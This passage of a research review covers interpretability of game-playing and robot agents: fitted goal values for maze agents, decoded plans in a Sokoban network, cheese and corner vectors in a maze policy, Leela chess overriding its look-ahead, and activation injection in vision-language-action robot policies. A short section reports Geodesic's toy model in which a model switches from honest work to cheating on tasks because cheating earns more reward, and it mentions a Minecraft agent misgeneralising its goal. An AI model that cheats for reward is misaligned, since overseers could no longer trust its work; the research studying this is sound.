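After the first stage, the red cross already has a value of 1 because it is red. Its value needs to rise by only 1 more, and red and cross share that increase equally. Red therefore gains value, and cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. The second stage doesn't reduce the value of diamonds. If the agent now meets a red diamond and a red cross, the diamond's value is higher by 0.5, so when the agent reaches one of them, it should choose the diamond 62% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded it only for reaching the cross.

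The full method also uses a table of numbers, S, that allows features to learn at different speeds and to affect one another. Let φ_g be a list of 0s and 1s that marks the features of the training goal, and let φ′ do the same for another object or feature. If the values start at zero, training on the goal gives the other object a value of

v′ = (1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ_g) / (φ_g · SSᵀφ_g).

The product SSᵀ measures similarity. Based on Brown and Young's numbers, about 67% of a red cross's value comes from its shape, while only 44% of a red diamond's value comes from its shape and the rest from its colour. This matches the different behaviour of agents trained on those two goals. Training on a red diamond also gives circles about 18% of the goal's value, although no agent was ever rewarded for reaching a circle. Presumably the network can't easily tell diamonds from circles, since each object is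 only 16 pixels wide.

Training an agent with a distractor present also lowers the value it places on the distractor's features, because this makes it more likely to reach the goal. For example, an agent that has to pass a blue ring to reach a red cross should become less attracted to blue things and to rings.

A second calculation adjusts S, τ and the common starting value until the simulated preferences match the observed preferences of trained agents as closely as possible. They contain 57 adjustable numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents.

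### How good the predictions are

Brown and Young compared latent policy gradients with simpler methods on agents whose preferences had not been used in the fitting. They measured the error as the average of Σ p̂ log(p̂/q), where p̂ is how often an agent produced each of the three outcomes and q is the predicted probability. This error is zero for perfect predictions.

| Method | New pipelines of familiar kinds | Fitted to one-stage training, tested on two-stage | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
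|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Treats all stages as simultaneous | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Ignores effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The second column of figures is the most impressive, because the method had no data on the effect of a second stage and its error was still half that of uniform guessing. The comparison with the last-stage method confirms that an agent's history matters. Ignoring the order of the stages makes the predictions only slightly less accurate, although the experiments found clear effects of order. Brown and Young conclude that those effects account for only a small part of the variation and that their model may not yet capture them properly.

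Most of the remaining error comes from using a simple model of preferences rather than from predicting those preferences in advance. Brown and Young's method had an error of 0.151 when fitted to all the agents. The error was still 0.125 when they used each agent's actual choices to find the best possible value for each colour and shape, and it fell to 0.092 when they gave each agent a separate score for every object. Predicting preferences from training alone therefore added about 0.027 to the error, and assuming that an object's score is the sum of its colour and shape values added slightly more.

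The method fitted to all the data identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut cases. The figure fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object and recalculated the preferences from the rest. The drop is probably due to pairs in which the agent rarely pursued either object, so a few episodes decide which one counts as preferred.

In these tests, "unseen" means only that the training pipelines were new to the method. It already had data on other agents' choices between the same pairs of objects. Latent policy gradients thus let an observer apply what they have learned from similar agents to a new training history, but they still require relevant observations. For example, predicting how agents would treat a purple star would first require observing some agents that had encountered one.

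Brown and Young also used only one agent per pipeline. The colour experiments showed that a change of seed can reverse a preference, and they didn't measure how often that would happen with their agents. Their predictions could hardly have been so accurate if chance had determined most preferences, but a rare outlier would barely affect an average over 298 agents.

The setting is far from a generalist agent in other ways. All the agents had the same type of network, learned with the same algorithm and only walked through mazes, without instructions. A household robot's choice between a cup and a jug should depend on what its owner has just asked for, so one fixed score per object couldn't describe that choice. The robot's goals also may not break down into a colour and a shape.

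### From mazes to language models

The maze study is a first trial of developmental cognitive interpretability, a research programme that aims to explain an AI system's behaviour through quantities such as goals and beliefs, and to model how those quantities change during training. Applying this programme to language models depends on four assumptions.

| Assumption | Evidence from mazes | Evidence from language models |
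|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in unfamiliar situations has some structure | Agents chose consistently between new pairs of objects | Models show systematic tendencies, but these can depend heavily on context |
| A few understandable quantities capture that structure | 24 scores predicted most of 276 preferences | Single scores fit some preferences, but several rankings often fit better |
| Information about training is enough to predict those quantities | Simulated training predicted most preferences | No direct test |
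| What researchers learn from some systems applies to others with new training, in new situations | Predictions held for new pipelines, but with familiar test objects | No direct test |

The programme's proponents have said they are applying latent policy gradients to simple training meant to shape a language model's character. In later posts, up to November 2026, Young describes other experiments with language models but reports no result from this one.

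Indirect evidence suggests that earlier training can determine what a language model learns from later training. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions in two ways. When it began by calling itself Alice, it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and when it began by calling itself Bob, it did the opposite. The questions under the two labels were identical, and at first the model used each name about half the time.

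They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model soon called itself Alice every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Training on label B had the opposite effect. Someone who knew about Alice and Bob could have predicted that the model would stop answering half the questions, but someone who knew only that the developers had rewarded correct answers would not have.

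In another version, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled the questions by year and planted policies that stopped answering questions dated after 2024, 2025 or 2026. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions fixed the refusals for that year, and further training on 2026 questions fixed the refusals for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Because the researchers planted these policies, the experiments show that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. They also don't test whether a few simulated values could have predicted the failures.

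Geodesic Research, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge to which Young belongs, has found that early training can give a language model lasting tendencies towards good behaviour, but doesn't consider this a complete solution once developers apply heavy reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows mathematically why the starting point might matter. In the model, an agent chooses between a few strategies, and each update to a strategy is proportional to

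(probability of the strategy) × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose two strategies both earn a reward of 1, a third earns 0, and the agent uses them 20%, 10% and 70% of the time. The average reward is 0.3, so the updates for the two successful strategies are proportional to 0.14 and 0.07. The strategy that was more common at the start gains more and eventually dominates. If the two start out equal, whichever the agent happens to try more often in the first few rounds gets ahead. This may be how the random seed determines which of two equally rewarded strategies an agent comes to prefer, though nobody has shown that it explains the maze agents.

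An early goal keeps its advantage only while the alternatives get equal reward. Geodesic also considers a model that can complete 80% of its tasks honestly but can cheat successfully on all of them. If cheating is rare enough at first, the model learns to work honestly, but with enough further training it switches to cheating because cheating gets more reward. So although early preferences persisted in the mazes, a good early goal may not survive training that rewards something else.

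Geodesic stresses that these calculations don't prove that language models behave this way, and proposes experiments to test whether they do. In one, researchers would teach a model to call software bugs "goblins" in its written reasoning, then train it to write code with a reward that didn't depend on the word. They would vary how often the model used the word before the coding training and measure how often it still did afterwards.

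## Looking inside game-playing agents for plans and goals

The scores that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents predict which object an agent will go to, but they don't describe what happens in the network when the agent chooses. Two other groups looked inside game-playing agents to find out. One found plans in a network that solves box-pushing puzzles. The other studied a version of the mouse that ran to the corner where its cheese used to be, and found several competing influences on its route. Both agents play only one game, but they are useful to study because their activations are laid out like the game board, so researchers can see which part of the network deals with which square.

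### A puzzle and its player

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse and onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck for good, and one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used 8-by-8 boards with four boxes and four targets.

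Their agent, a 2019 design called DRC, was trained by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. It has no explicit world model for trying out moves. Its network has three layers, each with a memory that carries over from one move to the next. Each layer's memory is an 8-by-8 grid, with 32 numbers for each square of the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a tick.

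DRC agents solve more puzzles when they have extra time before their first move. Planning could explain this, but so might a large collection of rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard. An agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They tested for this by decoding a plan from the activations, watching it form, and editing it to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

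### Decoding the plan

Bush and colleagues looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct value depends on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could determine it only after the game had finished.

They trained linear probes to predict these values from the network's memory. The smallest probe took only the 32 numbers for a single square as input. For comparison, they trained other probes on the raw board, because a probe might succeed by computing the agent's likely route itself. The probes on the memory did far better in all three layers. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input helped the probes on the raw board a lot, but hardly helped those on the memory. A probe given one square cannot compute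 a route across the board, so the network must already have computed it and stored the result at that square.

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board. The arrows usually formed paths from boxes to particular targets. Some were wrong or missing, more often in the agent's route than in the boxes' routes.

### Watching the plan change

The arrows change from tick to tick. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This was the shortest route, but the box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching another box. Over the next few ticks, the agent replaced this plan with a longer route that worked. In other levels, it changed which box should go to which target.

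The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, and several grew at once. Searching from both ends is called bidirectional search, and it is often efficient because two short searches that meet in the middle usually examine fewer possibilities than one long search. The agent also formed sensible plans on boards unlike those in training, including some with extra boxes and some where a wall appeared partway through the game.

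This is the weakest of the three tests, because it relies on people interpreting selected examples, many from handmade levels. An experiment with extra thinking time gives it some support. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five moves in 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The plans they decoded predicted its later behaviour better as the ticks went by. They also examined the network after every million moves of early training. Versions whose plans were easier to decode gained more from extra time, which suggests that the benefit comes from improving the plan.

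### Editing the plan

The last test was to change the plan and see whether the agent followed the new one. If g is the list of 32 numbers for a square in one layer, and w_k is the list of weights that a probe uses to detect direction k, the edit is simply

g′ = g + w_k.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for one direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. They tested edits to the agent's path on 200 levels and edits to a box's path on another 200, then repeated the tests with random numbers of about the same size in place of the weights.

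| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | With random edits | Box takes the long route | With random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits succeeded surprisingly often, probably because disturbing the squares on the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. Their success rate also varied greatly from one set of random numbers to another. The result is therefore clearest for boxes in the third layer, where the real edit worked about 20 times as often as the random one. The real edits only ruled out the short route and gave the first step of the long one, and the agent worked out the rest. That would be hard to explain if the decoded arrows were a by-product that the network never used.

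### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied another DRC network of the same size and found the plan without probes. Each of the network's three layers records 32 numbers, called channels, for every square, which makes 96 channels in total. Of these, 59 directly record future movement. In one channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers stopped these 59 channels from carrying information from one move to the next, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and to a random 37 of the 59 by 41.3%.

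The network's weights show how the plan grows. One set of weights starts short path segments next to boxes and targets. A second set extends each segment by copying its activation to the next square in the same direction, or round a corner if the way ahead is blocked. These weights encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a model of the game. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. This is a mechanism for evaluating plans, which the examples from Bush and colleagues only suggested. When two paths leave the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

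Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to predict that strengthening the path-extending weights would keep long paths from fading. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, where paths are short. They multiplied those weights by 1.4, and the agent then solved a 40-by-40 level.

They also tested how reliably different edits could make the agent change its action at a given moment. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, and probe-based edits 82.5%. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Probes did worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

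Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is a real example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. They treat the strength of a path's activation as the network's estimate of the path's value. This estimate differs from the training reward, which deducted 0.1 points for each move, because the activations do not get weaker as a path gets longer. The agent prefers short paths because they are the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. An observer who assumed the agent's goal was to save moves would usually predict its behaviour correctly, but would be wrong whenever a longer path connected first.

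### What predicts the mouse's choice

Nearly all of the Sokoban agent's plans serve its one kind of task, but the maze network's goal is harder to identify. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which had been trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5-by-5 squares. The network has 3.5 million weights and takes an image of the maze as input.

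Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes and looked at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time, with over a third fewer errors. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the dividing square, or far from that square in a straight line.

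The first distance contributed most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point, partly because those two usually rise and fall together. The straight-line distance is a surprising factor, because an agent that cared only about reaching the cheese quickly would consider only the number of steps, which can be large even when the cheese is just behind a wall. Mini and colleagues think that seeing cheese nearby makes the agent more likely to pursue it, though they are less confident about the straight-line distance than about the number of steps.

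They conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. Fixed scores for the cheese and the corner, like those that worked for Brown and Young's coloured objects, would therefore not be enough to predict its behaviour, which also depends on the layout of the maze.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 that were most active where the cheese was. They then replaced these 11 channels' activations with those from a different maze, a technique called activation injection. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in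 11%. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, but they must also carry other information.

A much smaller edit also worked. Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 activations at this point in the network to a high value, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure their control, they took the probability of each correct move on the direct path to a chosen square and calculated the geometric mean,

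(π_1 × π_2 × … × π_t)^(1/t),

which allows a fair comparison between long and short paths. In 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those rates, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a single wrong move 1.3% and 2.6% of the time. It can recover from wrong moves, but this is far from precise control.

Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways that the researchers didn't find. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the path to the top right corner. The network still tended to head for that corner even when it registered cheese in a false location.

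Mini and colleagues next tried to adjust each pull separately. They recorded the activations in a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version whose path reached further into the top right. Adding it drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the mouse away. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects.

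Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representations of a goal, but the channels could equally be a belief-like record of where the cheese is. In most mazes, subtracting the cheese vector had much the same effect as removing the cheese from the image, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. This suggests that the edit hides the cheese from the rest of the network rather than weakening the network's response to cheese. The corner vector is a better candidate for a change in the goal itself, but nobody has found the mechanism behind it.

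Predicting the two agents' behaviour requires different kinds of evidence. An observer can read off the Sokoban agent's route and expect the agent to follow it, unless the route changes in the next few ticks. Finding the channels for cheese in the mouse's network is not enough to predict its path. The observer also has to know how strongly the mouse is drawn to the corner in that particular maze, because finding one goal inside a network doesn't establish that it is the only goal or that it will determine what the agent does.

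### When later layers override the plan

Something else in the network can also override a plan. Leela Chess Zero is a much stronger specialist, whose network chooses good chess moves even without the search program that normally assists it. Earlier work found that the network represents future moves and uses them. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced this look-ahead up to seven moves ahead and found that the network considers several lines of play, although this varies greatly with the position.

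Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped at each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, Leela would have chosen the winning move if stopped at a middle layer, but its final output was a different move. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. A probe could decode the player's move after next in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of the puzzles Leela solved, and interfering with the look-ahead made the winning move less likely.

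The winning moves in these puzzles were mostly sacrifices and checks, but the chess network Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that its last layers increasingly favour safety. When they edited the activations to reduce the network's response to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit led it to solve 519 that it had previously failed and to fail 129 that it had previously solved.

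Leela's training method would have put an average of 93.1% of the weight on the winning move if these positions had come up in training, so the method was not at fault. The positions probably never came up, and a habit that works well in ordinary games carried over to rare positions where it fails. Someone who had found only the look-ahead would have wrongly predicted that Leela would play the winning move, and unusual cases like these are where predictions are most useful.

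### Larger and more general agents

Researchers have taken only parts of this method beyond board-like games. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT, a large agent that plays Minecraft from video, but did not decode a plan from it. VPT takes 3 to 10 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, but its memory covers only six seconds. It attends mostly to the last four frames and to a few key moments further back, which may be how it keeps to the task. Their interventions also showed that when a villager in brown clothes stands still under leaves, the agent mistakes the villager for a tree trunk and punches the villager to death. They call this goal misgeneralisation, though it could also be a false belief about what is under the leaves.

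Language models are the most general networks researchers have examined in this way, but so far mainly in small grid worlds. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict GPT-OSS-20B's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned in writing and 66.5% of the time afterwards. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would score 25% on one move and 0.1% on five, but it is an easier baseline to beat than the raw board, which Bush and colleagues used.

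In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify the better action in a grid world where the agent sees only adjacent squares. Across three language models, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34 to 58% of situations, while the reverse happened in less than 2%. This is weaker evidence of a plan than the Sokoban probes provided, because these probes learned to predict what the agent should do rather than what it would do. They show only that the information is available. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had little consistent effect. A different edit, based on how activations change when one action becomes better than another, worked more reliably. Used together with the probe, it raised one model's average score on a simulated shopping site from 0.358 to 0.452.

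Researchers can also intervene on a model's written reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted GPT-OSS-20B at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. In the median case, its choice stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated a decision in its reasoning, its choice had almost always settled earlier, typically by more than 500 tokens. Replacing the reasoning with text from another decision redirected the model's move, while editing the model's activations gave only limited control.

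One likely reason edits work less well here is that a language model has no grid matching the squares of the game. The Sokoban, maze and chess networks all keep information about each square in a matching place in the network, so researchers know where to look and what to change.

AI systems may soon make these studies easier to repeat. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether the network planned. The agents had no access to the original paper or the web. On average, they rediscovered 75.8% of the paper's 11 main findings. They did best at decoding and worse at causal interventions, and they missed the bidirectional search.

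Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without recurrent memory, and preliminary evidence in a simple version of Pac-Man. They left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Researchers could look for planning in NitroGen, because Magne and colleagues have released its weights. But they would first have to decide what to probe for, and "the direction in which a box will leave this square" has no obvious equivalent across all of NitroGen's games.

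## Looking inside robot policies for beliefs about objects and tasks

Deciding what to look for is easier in a robot policy than in NitroGen. To put a bowl on a plate, a policy should represent where the bowl is, whether the gripper is holding it, and where the arm should go next. Researchers have found signs of all three. It is harder to tell whether an internal state that seems to represent the bowl tracks the bowl itself or only the spot where the bowl stood in training.

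### What probes recover from OpenVLA

OpenVLA, released in 2024, is a vision-language-action model with 7 billion weights. It learned by behaviour cloning from nearly a million recordings of real robots, and it outputs each movement as seven tokens, much as Gato does. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on OpenVLA's activations during ten tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms. In each task, the arm has to pick up one of two black bowls and put it on a plate.

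The researchers recorded five successful runs of each task and trained two probes at each of the network's 33 layers. One was for facts about objects, such as whether the bowl was on the plate, and the other was for facts about the action, such as whether the gripper was holding the bowl and which object the arm should move towards. Accuracy was above 90% at most layers for both kinds of fact, but clearly lower at the first layer. The researchers had expected facts about objects to appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, but found no such order.

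These accuracies are less impressive than they look. The researchers discarded a fact only if it was true in under 1% or over 99% of frames, so a probe that always predicted "no" would be 95% accurate on a fact that was true in 5% of frames. Apart from the two bowls, every object started in the same place in all ten tasks, and the arm always carried a bowl to the plate. A probe could therefore use the closed gripper alone to predict that the arm should move towards the plate. Lu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of variety made probing much easier.

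Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for a world model in the same network. Let e_t be the network's initial numerical description of the scene at step t, before its main layers process it, and let a_t be the activations in one of those layers. They trained probes to predict the change

e_{t+K} − e_t

from a_t, for values of K from 1 to 30 steps. Across the four groups of LIBERO tasks, the best probes explained 9 to 18% of the variation in the change after one step, 33 to 55% after ten steps and 52 to 67% after thirty. Short-term changes are mostly noise, which is probably why they were harder to predict. Probes that could use the activations always did better than probes limited to e_t, so the network's layers had added information about what would happen next.

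That information may not amount to a world model, which has to predict what would follow from different actions. The arm always did what the policy normally does, and each task unfolds in much the same way every time. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the point in the routine at which the bowl usually rises, even if the network contained no information about what would happen if the arm moved differently. Molinari and colleagues also averaged the activations over the whole image, so they could not intervene on particular parts of the scene.

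The evidence was weak in an early version of OpenVLA, stronger after more training on varied robot data, and weaker again in versions that developers trained further on LIBERO itself. Narrow training may therefore improve a robot's scores on a set of tasks while making it represent less about the consequences of those tasks.

### When the object is somewhere else

Many models complete over 90% of LIBERO's standard tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that these are the same tasks the models trained on, with the objects shifted so little that people can hardly see the difference. When the researchers moved the target further, OpenVLA and π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) failed every time the shift exceeded 0.2 simulator distance units. π0.5 coped with somewhat larger shifts but failed every time beyond about 0.4.

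The arm usually reached for the place where the object had stood in training. In one example, the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, and the gripper closed on the air where the bottle had been. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked it up. The arm also moved in nearly the same way when they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters.

This resembles the mouse that ran to the corner where its cheese used to be. But the mouse was pursuing a location, since it found its way to the corner through mazes it had never encountered, whereas an arm that merely repeats a stored movement isn't pursuing anything.

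Ordinary tests can't distinguish a policy that looks for the soup from one that repeats a movement, because the soup was almost always in the same place during training. Probes have the same problem, because a probe trained to find the soup would receive the same labels as one trained to find that spot on the table.

### Injecting one task into another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used activation injection to try to separate the two explanations. They describe a policy that put soup into a basket as instructed, but dropped it off the table when they moved the basket five centimetres to the left. They studied five vision-language-action models with 450 million to 7 billion weights, and ACT, a small policy that takes no instructions. The study includes over 420,000 rollouts, or attempts at a task.

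They first recorded a policy's activations while it successfully did task A in scene A. They then gave it scene B and the instruction for task B. At every time step, they overwrote its activations at certain layers with the recorded ones.

They reasoned that if the recorded activations represented a concept such as "pick up the cup", the policy would look for a suitable object in scene B. If the activations represented a path to fixed coordinates, the arm would repeat its movements from scene A.

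To measure which happened, they compared the arm's action a_t with the actions it took in normal runs of the two tasks:

Δ_t = cos(a_t, a_t(A)) − cos(a_t, a_t(B)).

The cosine of two actions is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated, so Δ_t is positive when the arm's movement is more like task A. The override rate is the share of cases with Δ_t above 0.05, excluding ties (cases with Δ_t between −0.05 and 0.05). Excluding ties changes the rate a lot for some models.

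| Model | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

π0.5 followed the injected task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, and it completed the task it had been given in only 2.6%. For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the figures with ties also use a different measure, based on the velocity of the gripper. On the original measure, X-VLA's rate with ties is only 39.5%. The injection did not change ACT's actions at all, so ACT is no help as a control here.

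Another reason the models' rates aren't fully comparable is that, in SmolVLA, Grant and colleagues overwrote only the contribution of one component in each layer. They attribute SmolVLA's lower rate to its alternating language and action layers, but this weaker edit could also explain it.

They also tested whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. When they injected random numbers of the same overall size into π0.5, the arm's movements resembled task A about as often as expected by chance (45.5% of 200 episodes), so the content of the recorded activations mattered. But when they injected the right activations in a shuffled order, 70 to 87% of episodes still counted as overrides, so an override doesn't necessarily mean that the arm followed the original path closely.

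### What the injection leaves open

The 99.6% figure is weaker evidence for stored paths than it seems, because the researchers overwrote only the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert, the part that generates movements. By that stage, the network has finished almost all of its computation and only has to convert the result into movement. A policy that had searched scene A for the soup would also have finished searching by then. Injecting its last layers into scene B would produce a movement towards the soup's old position, just as it would for a policy that had memorised the path.

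π0.5 generates its actions from random noise. When Grant and colleagues reused the original run's noise as well as its activations, the output matched the original action exactly. The injection therefore works much like playing back a recording. It shows that the last layers contain a specific movement rather than a general instruction the network could still apply to a new scene, but it doesn't show how the policy arrived at that movement.

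The same problem affects their experiment on a physical arm. They trained π0.5 further on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, such as putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. When they injected activations from the block task, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 trials, although it had been told to move the toy. When they injected activations from the toy task during the block task, it carried out the toy task in 18 of 26 trials. Without injection, it never did the wrong task.

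They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording and repeated the injection. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper there and released. If another block was there, the arm picked it up. Without the injection, the same policy reached the object in its new position, so the trials show what the injected activations contain, not that the policy normally ignores where objects are.

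Policies that nobody has interfered with give better evidence of stored paths. The arms that Zhou and colleagues tested reached for remembered positions on their own. Grant and colleagues found one LIBERO task in which π0.5 failed with all 25 of a consecutive series of starting layouts, although it succeeded with 23 and 20 out of 25 in the neighbouring series. X-VLA and SmolVLA failed with the same 25 layouts. This looks like dependence on particular coordinates, since a policy that was generally weak at the task would have failed more evenly across the layouts. When the recording on the physical arm ended and the interference stopped, the policy repeated fragments of its training tasks at the same positions as in training.

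The researchers say these policies have learned a coordinate-bound motor program, meaning a stored movement tied to fixed positions in the workspace. On the evidence so far, this accurately describes many failures of policies trained on LIBERO, but π0.5 can also follow a moved object when it controls a physical arm. A more decisive experiment would inject only the part of an early layer that represents which object to fetch, then check whether the arm finds that object in the new scene.

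### How much the instruction matters

A policy that identifies its task from the scene may hardly need an instruction. Grant and colleagues tested this by leaving the instruction blank. In one group of LIBERO tasks, the objects on the table largely reveal the task. In another, ten tasks share a single scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them.

| Model | Scene reveals the task: with instruction | Without | Ten tasks share a scene: with instruction | Without |
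|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |
| SmolVLA | 89% | 0% | – | – |

The researchers conclude that four of the five models rely less on the instruction than on vision when the scene reveals the task. The exception is SmolVLA, which failed all 500 attempts without an instruction. Yet on MetaWorld, another set of simulated tasks, a different version of SmolVLA succeeded in 82% of easy tasks without an instruction and 85% with one, so whether SmolVLA needs an instruction depends on its training as well as its design.

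Linear probes could identify with over 99% accuracy which kind of instruction a model had received, even when the instruction barely affected its behaviour. When instructed not to do a task, π0.5 still did it in 29 of 30 attempts. An observer who predicted the policy's behaviour from the instruction found in its activations would therefore often be wrong.

Removing the instruction still lowered π0.5's success by about 60 percentage points, even where the scene revealed the task. Grant and colleagues suggest that the model needs an object's name to start the task but doesn't use it to decide where to move the arm, since changing the name had no significant effect on where the arm ended up. This can't be true in general, because π0.5 completed 93% of the tasks that share a scene, and only the instruction distinguishes those tasks from each other.

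They also found something closer to a goal-like structure. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, π0.5 did the chosen task in only 12 of 150 attempts. They then compared the model's activations under the real instruction with those under the filler, and reduced the difference to a single direction. Adding this direction at an early layer of the vision-language network raised successes to 113, compared with 139 for the real instruction. A random direction gave 6 successes, and a direction from another task gave 2.

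Similar edits worked in all five models except OpenVLA-OFT. This is good evidence that the edited activations help determine which task the policy performs. But the researchers calculated each edit from successful runs in the same scene, so they don't know whether it would produce the same kind of outcome in a different scene. They also didn't test whether the edit could override a conflicting instruction.

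The location of an edit affects how the robot fails. In the models with a separate action generator, injecting activations into that generator tended to make the arm move decisively to the wrong place, while injecting them into the vision-language network tended to make it stall. Grant and colleagues propose using this difference to diagnose failures. If an arm moved decisively to the wrong place, engineers would check the action generator first.

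### Steering speed, height and grip

Researchers can also change how a robot moves without replacing a whole task. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the fact that each layer of a transformer has a component whose output is a weighted sum,

FFN(x) = Σ f_i(x) w_i.

Each w_i is a list of numbers fixed in training, and the input x determines its weight f_i. The researchers identified which words each w_i would make more likely if the network were producing text. They then selected groups of w_i associated with words such as "fast", "slow" or "up", and held the weights f_i of one group at a fixed value while the robot acted.

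In simulation, activating the "fast" groups made OpenVLA's gripper move about 28% further on average than activating the "slow" ones. The difference ranged from almost nothing in some settings to nearly 150% in others. Activating the "up" groups in the later layers had about twelve times as much effect on average as activating them in the early layers. OpenVLA outputs only actions, and its robot training included no explanation of what each action token does. The results therefore suggest that word meanings learned from text still influence its movements.

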